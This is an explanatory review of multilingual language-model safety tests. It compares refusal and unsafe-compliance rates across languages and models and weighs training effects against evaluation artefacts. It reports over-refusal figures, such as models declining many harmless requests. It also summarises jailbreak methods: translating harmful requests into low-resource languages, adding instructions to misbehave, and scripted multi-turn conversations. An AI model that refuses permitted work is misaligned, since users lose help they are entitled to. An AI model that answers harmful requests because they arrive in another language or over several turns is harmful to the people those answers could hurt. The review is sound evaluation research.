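# Differences between languages and between models in language-model safety tests: training effects or evaluation artefacts?

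## What a safety gap between languages is and what could cause it

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, malware or weapons. How often the models refuse depends on the language of the request. A model that refuses a request in English may give a useful answer to the same request in Swahili or Bengali, and in some models the reverse happens. Models from different developers also differ from each other. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), work on the subject began in 2023, when one team found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages (those with little text in common training corpora) raised the rate at which they got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

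The language gap is the share of harmful requests in a given language that get usable harmful content, minus the share for the same requests in English. A positive gap means that the model is less safe in that language than in English, and a negative gap, called a reversed gap, means that it is safer. A gap may reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour caused by how its developer trained it, or it may be an evaluation artefact caused by translation, sampling, scoring or analysis.

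### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns languages and facts by predicting what comes next in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. After this stage, it will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. In tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, including refusals, and then rewards it for replies that people or other models rate more highly. Safety tuning is the part of tuning that deals with harmful requests, and most of a model's refusals come from it.

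English dominates pretraining, the first stage of training. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the share of each language in the pretraining text of several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It did this by having each model generate 100,000 random texts and counting the languages, on the assumption that the output resembles the training data. By this estimate, English made up 92.3% of the pretraining text for Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. English made up 43.0% of a sample from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

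Several studies call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Common Crawl calculates language shares by running an automatic detector on HTML pages, so they describe the web rather than any particular model's training data, which can be very different. Russian made up 9.8% of Takase and Honda's web sample but only an estimated 0.4% of Llama 3.1's text, and Chinese ranged from 2.6% in Llama 3.1 to 22.8% in Qwen 3.

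Safety tuning is probably at least as skewed towards English, though outsiders see less of it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were entirely in English. This is partly because native speakers are expensive to recruit, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out, and because the language models that could translate harmful examples cheaply often refuse to do it. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that safety research on other languages lagged well behind research on English, even for languages with plenty of text, and that the difference was growing. The imbalance matters because safety behaviour learned in English does not transfer reliably to other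 languages, according to the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

### From a request to a rate

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, followed the usual sequence in a small test run on a laptop. Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, answered every version, and a second model, called a judge model, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. For the 75 requests that Gaikwad kept for the final count, there were no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages combined, a language gap of 9.3 percentage points.

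Each step can introduce errors. An error that affects all languages equally changes the rates but not the gap, so the errors that matter here are those that affect some languages more than others.

The choice of requests is one source of evaluation artefacts. Gaikwad dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, which made it look safer in Yoruba than it was. Familiarity with the requests may instead make a model look safer in English than it is. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models in English and Somali, and notes that the English versions came from well-known benchmarks that may have been in the models' tuning data. The Somali versions were almost certainly new to the models.

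Translation can also cause a gap, because a translator can soften a request or lose its point, leaving the model with nothing to refuse. Under the annotation guidelines of *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on African languages, annotators mark each machine translation into their native language as good or bad. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model for a similar check. It rejected 270 of 3,355 prompts, most of them with machine-translated parts, for losing the original intent. It also wrongly rejected 24 unaltered English prompts.

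The model then receives the request, usually preceded by some general instructions. Dahir used the same English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest for both languages, so the Somali requests came with a safety cue in a different language. The size and direction of any effect this had are unknown. The answer may also hit a length limit. Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) cut off 10.0% of one model's replies, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language combinations. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the share of replies cut off fell to 0.8%. A reply that is cut off may end before the part that a judge would call harmful.

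Labels depend heavily on the judge. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, changing the judge model raised the share of the same replies labelled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. Averaging the labels also involves a choice about replies that fit no label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) keeps ambiguous replies in the total when it computes a rate. In Dahir's test, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 25 Somali requests, complied with 4 and gave 71 unclear replies. Its refusal rate is 25% with the unclear replies in the total and 86% without them. Small samples add noise. One of Gaikwad's figures, 24% for Yoruba on a subset of 25 requests, comes from six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

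### What the labels mean

A harmless example makes the labels easier to tell apart. A bookshop's chatbot must never give away the ending of a detective novel, and a customer asks it who the murderer is.

- **Refusal:** the chatbot declines, changes the subject or only warns about spoilers.
- **Unsafe compliance:** it names the gardener, who did it.
- **Unrelated answer:** it replies with a recipe for bread, or with a string of broken sentences.
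- **Over-refusal:** another customer asks who wrote the novel, and the chatbot declines to say.

Two papers can report different refusal rates for identical replies, because they classify mixed replies differently. Suppose the chatbot says that it is not allowed to tell, and then says that it was the gardener. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts this as a refusal, because it counts any explicit statement of refusal, even if the forbidden content follows. It does not count warnings or changes of subject. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* labels a disclaimer followed by the content as compliance, and a deflection as refusal. If the chatbot instead remarks that murderers in such novels usually have a motive, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls the reply partial compliance, because it sounds cooperative but gives nothing usable, and groups it with the refusals. Because so many real replies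 are mixed, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal and bases its final verdict on what the reply enables.

Even with one definition, the refusal rate does not determine the unsafe compliance rate. The numbers below are invented, and each row covers 100 harmful requests.

| | Refusals | Unsafe compliance | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, English | 95 | 2 | 3 |
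| Model A, other language | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| Model B, English | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B, other language | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Refusals fall by 35 points in both models. The language gap is 2 points for model A and 28 for model B.

In Dahir's results, Cohere's Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B refused similar numbers of the 100 Somali requests, 5 and 7 respectively, but their compliance changed in opposite directions between English and Somali. Aya's refusals fell from 83 in English to 5 in Somali, and its compliance also fell, from 17 to 4. Llama's compliance rose from 0 to 12. Llama's Somali compliance figure needs some caution, because Dahir's label covers any substantive engagement with the request and none of those 12 replies was a coherent passage of Somali.

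### Seven explanations and what they predict

If a careful test does find a gap, there are at least seven possible explanations, and what else a researcher should expect to see depends on the explanation.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Thin pretraining in the language | The model is also worse at harmless tasks there, and the gap follows the language's share of that model's own training text |
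| Thin safety tuning in the language | The model handles harmless tasks well there but refuses less; adding refusal examples in the language narrows the gap |
| Different developer policies | Models differ in English as well, and the stricter ones also refuse more harmless requests |
| Bad translation | The gap changes when a skilled native speaker rewrites the requests |
| Failure to understand | Unrelated answers increase, for harmless requests too |
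| Culturally foreign content | Results change when the people, places and institutions in a request change and the language does not |
| Biased judging | The gap changes when another judge labels the same replies |

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between the first two explanations, which both attribute the gap to too little data. In their account, pretraining coverage could affect whether a model recognises a request as harmful, and tuning coverage could affect whether it then refuses. They tested neither explanation, and few people outside the developers could, because developers rarely publish the language mix of either stage. The estimates by Takase and Honda do allow specific predictions from the pretraining explanation. If it is right, Chinese should be a smaller handicap for Qwen 3 than for Llama 3.1, and Russian may be a handicap for both, even though it is common online.

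Thin pretraining often leaves a model unable to understand a request, but this can push the result the opposite way, because a model that cannot follow a request cannot give usable harmful help with it. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests with free-form answers often confuse safety with basic grammatical failure in languages with thin pretraining. The remedy is to ask harmless questions as well. Dahir did this with 50 Somali prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a helpful reply to 2% of them and Qwen-2.5-7B to none. Safety tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain how those models responded to harmful prompts. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones. The two sets are small and each was labelled by a different process, but harm does not seem to have triggered Aya's refusals in Somali.

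Developer policies mainly explain differences between models. A company that wants a cautious product will accept more over-refusal, which should appear in every language unless the company sets different refusal thresholds for different languages. Neuwinger and colleagues report something close to this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated HarmBench requests, but Qwen refused 3.5% of matched harmless requests and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. A stricter threshold at OpenAI could explain this difference, but so could other differences in training, and the study did not examine company policies. Its human raters also agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so both over-refusal figures may be too high. Even so, measuring only unsafe answers would have missed the difference between the two models. Sabadin and colleagues similarly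 argue that researchers studying automated content moderation should measure wrongly flagged speech and missed harm together.

A request's subject can matter as much as its language. A question about an American agency, even when translated into Korean, is one a Korean user might never ask. In transcreation, researchers adapt the people, places and institutions to the other country while keeping the request's intent. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) varied language and national setting separately for English and Korean, and found that in some models the effect of one depends on the other. A test that only translates requests may therefore misjudge how a model treats the requests that people in the other country make.

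A judge can create a gap where none exists only if it errs more often, or in a different direction, in one language than in the other, so a strict judge is not necessarily a biased one. In the pilot by Zhou and colleagues, changing the judge nearly tripled the overall unsafe rate, but the difference between prompts with the harmful part in Chinese and those with it in English only fell from 11.5 to 9.9 points.

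These explanations can all apply at once, and they tend to occur together. When a language has little text online, it is likely that models have weak pretraining and little safety tuning in it, that translation programs handle it poorly, and that judge models misread it. A finding that gaps are wider in low-resource languages is therefore compatible with most of the explanations in the table. Gaikwad says the laptop test cannot show how much of its 9.3-point gap comes from each of translation, classifier noise, thin pretraining and cultural framing.

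The causes can also cancel each other out. Suppose a model with limited safety tuning in some language attempts to answer 20 of 100 harmful requests in that language, against 5 in English. If its command of the language is so weak that only a quarter of those 20 answers are usable, while all five English answers are, the unsafe compliance rate is 5% in both languages and there is no gap. Better pretraining in that language, with no change to the safety tuning, would then make the model less safe because more of its answers to harmful requests would be usable.

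## Single translated requests: results across languages and models

In the simplest test of a language gap, researchers translate a harmful request and send it to a model with no earlier conversation. In 2023 such tests found large gaps in the leading models of the time. Recent results are mixed. One team repeated a 2023 test on newer models and found that the gap had nearly vanished in most of them, but a test in many more languages found that translation turned between 22% and 44% of safe answers into unsafe ones, depending on the model.

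### Early results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public benchmark, into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. They translated the answers back into English, and human annotators labelled each one as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. In English, GPT-4 engaged with five of the 520 requests.

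This study's well-known 79% figure combines four low-resource languages, counting an instruction if GPT-4 engaged with it in any of the four. Zulu had the highest rate of any single language, at 53%, and the four averaged 35%. English had only one attempt per instruction, so the jump from under 1% to 79% exaggerates the difference a person writing in one language would see. It is fairer to compare the 79% with the 11% for four high-resource languages combined in the same way.

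The table gives percentages for English, the four low-resource languages and Bengali, which the study classed as mid-resource. The last column leaves out the unclear answers.

| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear | Engaged, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 47 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86 |
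| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 49 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 76 |

GPT-4 was safer in Hmong than in Zulu by the usual measure, but it refused hardly any Hmong requests. Two-thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear, often because it named the language or translated the request into English instead of responding to it. GPT-4 might well have been less safe if it had known Hmong better. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether the unclear answers came from bad translations or from GPT-4's weakness in the language, and they say their work shows how the safeguards fail, not why. Their "engaged" label also covers more than unsafe compliance, because an answer could be on topic but of little use. Many of the answers were coherent and harmful, though less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak prompt.

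At about the same time, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Researchers usually sort the languages into a high-resource group (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), a middle group (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and a low-resource group (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). In English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to two of the requests (0.63%) and GPT-4 to three (0.95%). According to the summary by Sabadin and colleagues, requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards.

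The MultiJail study also tested requests that came with an extra instruction to misbehave. This raised the unsafe rate in English to 72.1% for ChatGPT and 28.3% for GPT-4. The rates in the other languages were 80.9% and 40.7%, only about 9 and 12 points higher. According to the study, the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision, so the language makes little difference. If so, the size of a language gap depends on how strongly the test prompts the model to misbehave, and studies that differ in this will report different gaps.

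XSafety, the third benchmark of that year, is larger. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes it as having 2,800 items in 14 categories and ten widely spoken languages. Its makers drew on existing datasets in single languages, and annotators translated and checked the items. *All Languages Matter* (2023) used it to test ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open model. All four were much less safe in other languages than in English, and the worst results were in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The study attributes this to the small share of the models' pretraining text in those languages. That may be right, but Japanese is plentiful on the web, so a ranking of languages by Common Crawl share would not have predicted that it would be among the worst.

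A result from *All Languages Matter* is evidence against a lack of training data being the only cause. Adding a short safety instruction to the request cut the unsafe rate in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%. An instruction cannot improve a model's Russian or add refusal training, so the model must already have been able to recognise as harmful most of the requests it had answered unsafely.

M-ALERT, a later benchmark from *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), breaks safety scores down by category of harm. Within a single category, scores range from about 41 to 100 out of 100, depending on the model and language. LinguaSafe, another later benchmark, goes beyond literal translation by using culturally adapted material, according to *ROK-FORTRESS*.

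### The same requests, newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* mainly compares English with Korean, but it also reruns MultiJail on 13 models. For the rerun, it reports the unsafe rate in the low-resource group minus the rate in the high-resource group. This difference is close to the language gap but not identical, because English is only one of four languages in the high-resource group.

| Developer | Model | Low-resource minus high-resource (points) |
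|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | −0.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Google | Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | −1.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
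| LG | EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |

Nine of the 13 differences are negative or smaller than one point. The paper reports differences within one point of zero for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. It also dates all 13 models to 2025 and 2026, although Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and EXAONE 3.5 came out in 2024. These are the three smallest models in the table, and two of them have the largest differences. Without these three, the average difference falls from 2.6 points to 0.6, and most of the remainder comes from Mistral.

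The paper's significance tests are less helpful than the sizes of the gaps. Overall, the unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. If each of the rerun's 81,900 answers counted as a separate observation, chance would almost never produce this 2.3-point difference. The reported p-value is 0.24, which would normally mean that chance could easily explain the difference, so the test must have used far fewer units. For individual models, the paper marks Mistral's 8.8-point gap as significant but not Llama 3.1's 17.4-point gap, although both models answered the same requests.

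A better reason for caution is that the number of answers is exactly twice what one answer per model, language and request would give, and the paper does not explain why. If half the requests carried a malicious instruction, as in the 2023 study, that would help to explain why more than a fifth of answers were unsafe even in high-resource languages. It could also have hidden part of the language gap. Another reason is that MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it, including the translations. A gap that has closed on MultiJail may remain on requests that were not in their training data.

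Poor comprehension probably made GPT-4 look safer in Hmong than it was, but it is unlikely to explain the small safety gaps between languages in the strongest recent models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists ability scores by language for four of its models. The scores range from 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili, from 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba, and from 97.4% to 99.5% in German. They do not measure safety, and they exclude up to 1.7% of the questions, which were blocked by safety filters or went unanswered. But a model that can answer questions this well in Swahili can probably understand a one-sentence harmful request in it. If such a model is about as safe in Swahili as in English, the most likely reason is that its safety training carried over.

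As a check on different requests, Neuwinger and colleagues used translated requests from HarmBench to measure attack success in each language for several open models. The table gives their percentages for five models in five languages. Olmo is a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Amharic | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
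| GPT-OSS | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-31B | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama-70B | 5.0 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Olmo-32B | 3.0 | 13.9 | 25.1 | 7.8 | 18.2 |

Olmo's rate is eight times as high in Bengali as in Chinese, while Gemma's is slightly lower in Bengali. All five models received the same translations, so bad Bengali translations cannot be the whole reason for Olmo's result. The order of the languages also changes from model to model. Bengali is the worst of the five for Llama and Olmo, and Basque is the worst for Gemma. If a shortage of text on the web were the only cause, the order should be roughly the same for every model. The models differ in how their developers trained them, although these figures cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of safety tuning.

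### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

The results in *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) are much less reassuring. Migone put harmful requests to ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The bypass rate is the share of requests answered safely in English that got an unsafe answer after translation. It averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and safety testing and so has a commercial interest in finding that models need more of both. The company's press release describes what appears to be the same test, with ten models, 79 languages and 210,000 model-prompt pairs, or about 266 prompts per model in each language (Welo Data, 2026). This commercial interest does not make the result wrong, and the paper itself reports problems that weaken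 the company's message.

A bypass rate can be high even when there is no language gap. In this invented example, a model answers 100 requests in English and in translation.

| | Safe in translation | Unsafe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model gives 20 unsafe answers in each language, so the language gap is zero. But of the 80 requests it answers safely in English, it answers 16 unsafely in translation, a bypass rate of 20%. This rate excludes the 16 requests that it answers unsafely in English but safely in translation.

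The bypass rate describes the chances of an attacker who gets a refusal in English and tries again in another language, since only the 80 matter to that attacker. It also keeps a model that is unsafe in every language from looking like one with a translation problem. But it can never be negative, so it cannot detect a reversed gap, and random errors push it up. If a model is perfectly safe in both languages and the judge labels 10% of its answers unsafe at random, the language gap will be about zero and the bypass rate about 10%.

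Measuring how much of a bypass rate comes from such noise requires a comparison, such as the rate for French or for the same English request asked twice. Every language in this test apart from English was low-resource. Some of the 21.9% to 44.4% would probably have appeared in French too, but the figures don't show how much.

Migone also tried three ways of choosing which English answers to condition on, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although the answers were the same. This could happen because some methods test each model only on requests it answered safely in English. A lax model is then tested on only the most blatant requests, which it may also refuse in translation, while a strict model is tested on difficult ones too. Testing all the models on the same requests removes the lax model's advantage. A buyer cannot use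 these bypass rates to tell which of the ten is safest in low-resource languages.

The highest bypass rates clustered in certain language families, in much the same order for every model. This order is hard to interpret because it overlaps with what Migone calls translation degeneracy, meaning machine translations that break down. Languages may rank as dangerous partly because translation programs handle them badly. The differences between models remained significant after every control for translation degeneracy, which makes sense because all ten models received the same translations.

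### Why the two results differ

The measure explains only some of the disagreement between Migone and the MultiJail rerun. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of the test, also gives ordinary gaps between English and the low-resource languages. The gaps are 20 to 25 points for the worst-affected group of models, about 15 for another group and 6 to 9 for a third. A fourth group has a gap of less than 6 points because its models were already unsafe in English. These gaps are smaller than the bypass rates, as the example would suggest, but much larger than the near-zero differences that *ROK-FORTRESS* found for most models.

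The choice of languages probably matters more. According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Gaps in Indo-European and Austronesian languages were relatively small. MultiJail's low-resource group consists of Bengali (Indo-European), Javanese (Austronesian) and Swahili (Niger-Congo), and Swahili has far more text than most Niger-Congo languages. So the rerun mostly covers the kinds of language in which Welo Data found relatively small gaps. Welo Data also found no meaningful effect from a language's usual word order, which fits an explanation based on data better than one based on grammar.

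The requests also differ. Welo Data took its English prompts from public collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MultiJail itself, and ran them through commercial translation systems. As in Dahir's test, the models had probably been trained on the English versions but not the translations, which would widen the gap between English and the other languages. The models in the rerun may have been trained on both. Welo Data's prompts also included controversial and harmless ones, so its unsafe rates cover more than clearly harmful requests.

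Translation quality is another difference. In 2025 the company wrote that human review and spot checks had ensured that the translations kept their meaning. Migone's October 2026 paper instead treats broken translations as a confounder. A garbled request may get past a model's refusal training because it no longer looks harmful, and an automated grader given the original request may still rate the answer unsafe. In other cases a garbled request gets a useless answer, which lowers the rate of unsafe answers. The net effect on the average is unclear.

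The models also differ. Welo Data published its account on 10 December 2025, so if the test is the same one, the answers come from models of that year or earlier. *ROK-FORTRESS* includes some slightly newer models, such as GPT-5.2. A few months' difference in the models' age is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the mix of models could, since a small model such as Llama 3.1-8B has a gap of 17 points.

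Both studies can therefore be roughly right. Leading models now seem about as safe in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili as in high-resource languages, at least on well-known requests. A real safety gap probably remains in dozens of languages with less available text, particularly African ones, but its size is uncertain until someone repeats the test with translations by native speakers and a few high-resource languages for comparison.

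### Three open models in Indian languages

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B in English and five Indian languages. They took 140 prompts from AttaQ, a set of adversarial requests, and 140 from MM-SafetyBench, which covers real-world harms. A translation model produced the Indian-language versions, and students fluent in each language checked and corrected them. A larger Llama model then judged whether the model had refused each request and whether its answer was harmful. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models.

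| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 | |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 | +1.4 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 | +5.5 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 | +5.7 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | +16.4 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 | +17.3 |

The averages hide large differences between the models. GPT-OSS refused more than two-thirds of the requests and rarely gave a harmful answer. Qwen refused fewer than 20% of requests in most languages but produced only a moderate amount of harmful text. Llama's harmful rate passed 45% in both Gujarati and Kannada. The three models averaged 22.0% in Gujarati, so the other two averaged at most about 10%, and Llama accounts for most of the gap there.

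Shukla and colleagues conclude that safety weakens with a language's distance from English, but their figures do not support this well. Gujarati is closely related to Hindi and Marathi, yet its gap is three times Marathi's and twelve times Hindi's. Kannada belongs to an unrelated family, Dravidian, and has nearly the same gap as Gujarati. Shukla and colleagues also compare their Indian-language results with another team's results for French, German and Spanish, where refusal rates were above 80%. But that team used different models and prompts, and the refusal rate in Shukla and colleagues' own English test was only 39.3%. They acknowledge that the comparison is only indicative.

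The many answers that were neither refusals nor harmful are a larger problem. In one case, a model answered a Kannada request about online fraud with a few lines on the Kannada language and the region's silk. In Shukla and colleagues' own averages, such answers made up 56.0% of the total in both English and Gujarati. This contradicts their argument that these answers are a breakdown specific to Indian languages and much less common in English. They also note that the MM-SafetyBench prompts mostly led to hallucinated or off-topic answers. That benchmark was built for models that read both images and text, so some prompts may have made little sense without their pictures. If half the prompts could hardly produce a harmful answer in any language, the harmful rates and the gaps are both too low.

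Llama's result is still believable because other tests with different requests, translators and judges support it. The newer Llama 3.1-8B also had clear gaps in Gaikwad's laptop test and in the MultiJail rerun. Different methods tend to have different flaws, so when they agree about a model, its training is the likelier explanation. Takase and Honda estimated that English dominates Llama 3.1's pretraining text, which may partly explain the gaps. Llama 4 shows no such gap on MultiJail, so the weakness affects only some of Meta's models.

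### Four chatbots in Persian

All these tests use requests that a model should refuse. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, instead tested whether chatbots recognise and reject antisemitic ideas as well in Persian as in English. In ADL's *Lost in Translation*, all four chatbots tested (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) did worse in Persian. According to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026), the researchers used eight prompts and collected 800 answers, or about a dozen from each chatbot for each prompt in each language.

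When the researchers asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, nearly all of Gemini's English answers said that it does. Its Persian answers rarely said so, and some absolved Iran of responsibility. The prompt means much the same in both languages, so translation probably didn't cause the difference. Gemini's training text may have, since Persian sources on the subject probably include a good deal of Iranian state media. That would be a pretraining effect caused by the content of the Persian text rather than its scarcity.

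Another prompt asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". The chatbots identified the word as a slur in English but treated the Persian prompt as a question about political science. The two versions are not equivalent, because the Persian word, though derogatory, is common in everyday speech, while its literal English translation is rare and conspicuous. A chatbot that reacts to unusual, offensive words would do better in English even if its training were equally good in both languages. The Persian responses still fail Persian speakers, but the size of the difference depends partly on how unusual the word is in English.

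Some of the other differences may have little to do with safety training. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Gemini's English answers mentioned the war by name, while its Persian answers described what a future conflict might look like. Both differences would be expected if the chatbots searched the web for English questions but not for Persian ones. The ADL tested finished products, whose answers depend on search, filters and developer instructions as well as the model, so a gap in its results could come from any of these.

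## Conversations of several turns: scripted and led by people

A user can rephrase a request after a refusal, or spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless, without ever stating it outright. The model's earlier replies also become part of the text it responds to, so a model that has helped with half of a task may be more likely to help with the rest, while one that refuses early tends to keep refusing. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) ran automated five-turn conversations with six models, and 54.7% of the conversations produced an unsafe reply. The model refused the opening message in 29% of conversations, and only 6.6% of those produced an unsafe reply, which implies a rate of about 74% for the rest. Some of this difference probably comes from the opening messages themselves, because the most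 blatant ones draw the most refusals.

Translation can go wrong at every turn. If an attacker works in English and the conversation is in Hindi, five turns need ten translations, five of messages into Hindi and five of replies into English. After one garbled message, later messages can refer to things that never came up. An attacker who reads the replies can notice the misunderstanding and correct it, whereas a fixed script sends the same next message whatever the model has replied. Scripted and adaptive tests may therefore find different gaps between languages in the same model.

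### Scripts in four African languages

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. When the paper came out in May 2026, all seven were well behind their developers' newest models.

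The single requests came from MultiJail and the conversations from MHJ, a collection of 537 English conversations in which human attackers got past a model's safeguards. Marx and Dunaiski translated both sets with Google Translate, translated the results back into English and compared them with the originals on three automatic similarity measures. They kept only items that scored more than one standard deviation above the language's average on all three, which left 47 single requests and 55 conversations. They labelled the replies by hand as safe, harmful or unrelated.

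Single requests rarely produced harmful replies. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a harmful rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight replies) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). English had the lowest rate for every model. Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in the 2023 MultiJail study and conclude that safeguards have improved. Safeguards probably have improved, but the comparison exaggerates how much. The 83.49% almost certainly comes from the part of the 2023 study that added an instruction to misbehave to the requests, because it is close to ChatGPT's average there. Marx and Dunaiski describe no such instruction in their own test.

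They also used a chi-square test to check whether language predicted the type of reply. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if language made no difference. With all three labels, language clearly predicted the type of reply (chi-square 61.75, p < 0.001). When they merged the safe and unrelated replies, leaving only harmful and non-harmful ones, the statistic fell to 8.07 (p = 0.089), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

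The unrelated replies explain the difference between the two results. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 requests in English, but in isiXhosa it refuses 75 and gives unrelated replies to 22. The test with three labels detects this change, but the test with two labels does not, because it counts both refusals and unrelated replies as "not harmful". *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, distinguishes them with a "deflected" label.

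The p-value of 0.089 also does not rule out an effect of language on harmful replies. There were few harmful replies to compare, and English came out lowest in all seven models. That would be a surprising coincidence if language had no effect, even allowing for the models having answered the same requests.

The scripted conversations were far more successful. The table gives the percentage that produced harmful content.

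| Language | Lowest model | Highest model | Average of seven | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 83.6 (GPT-4o-mini) | 72.7 | |
| Afrikaans | 60.0 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 78.2 (GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3) | 69.4 | −3.4 |
| Kiswahili | 41.8 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 70.9 (GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3) | 62.3 | −10.4 |
| isiZulu | 21.8 (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 58.2 (GPT-4o-mini) | 49.1 | −23.6 |
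| isiXhosa | 21.8 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 58.2 (Grok-3-mini) | 45.7 | −27.0 |

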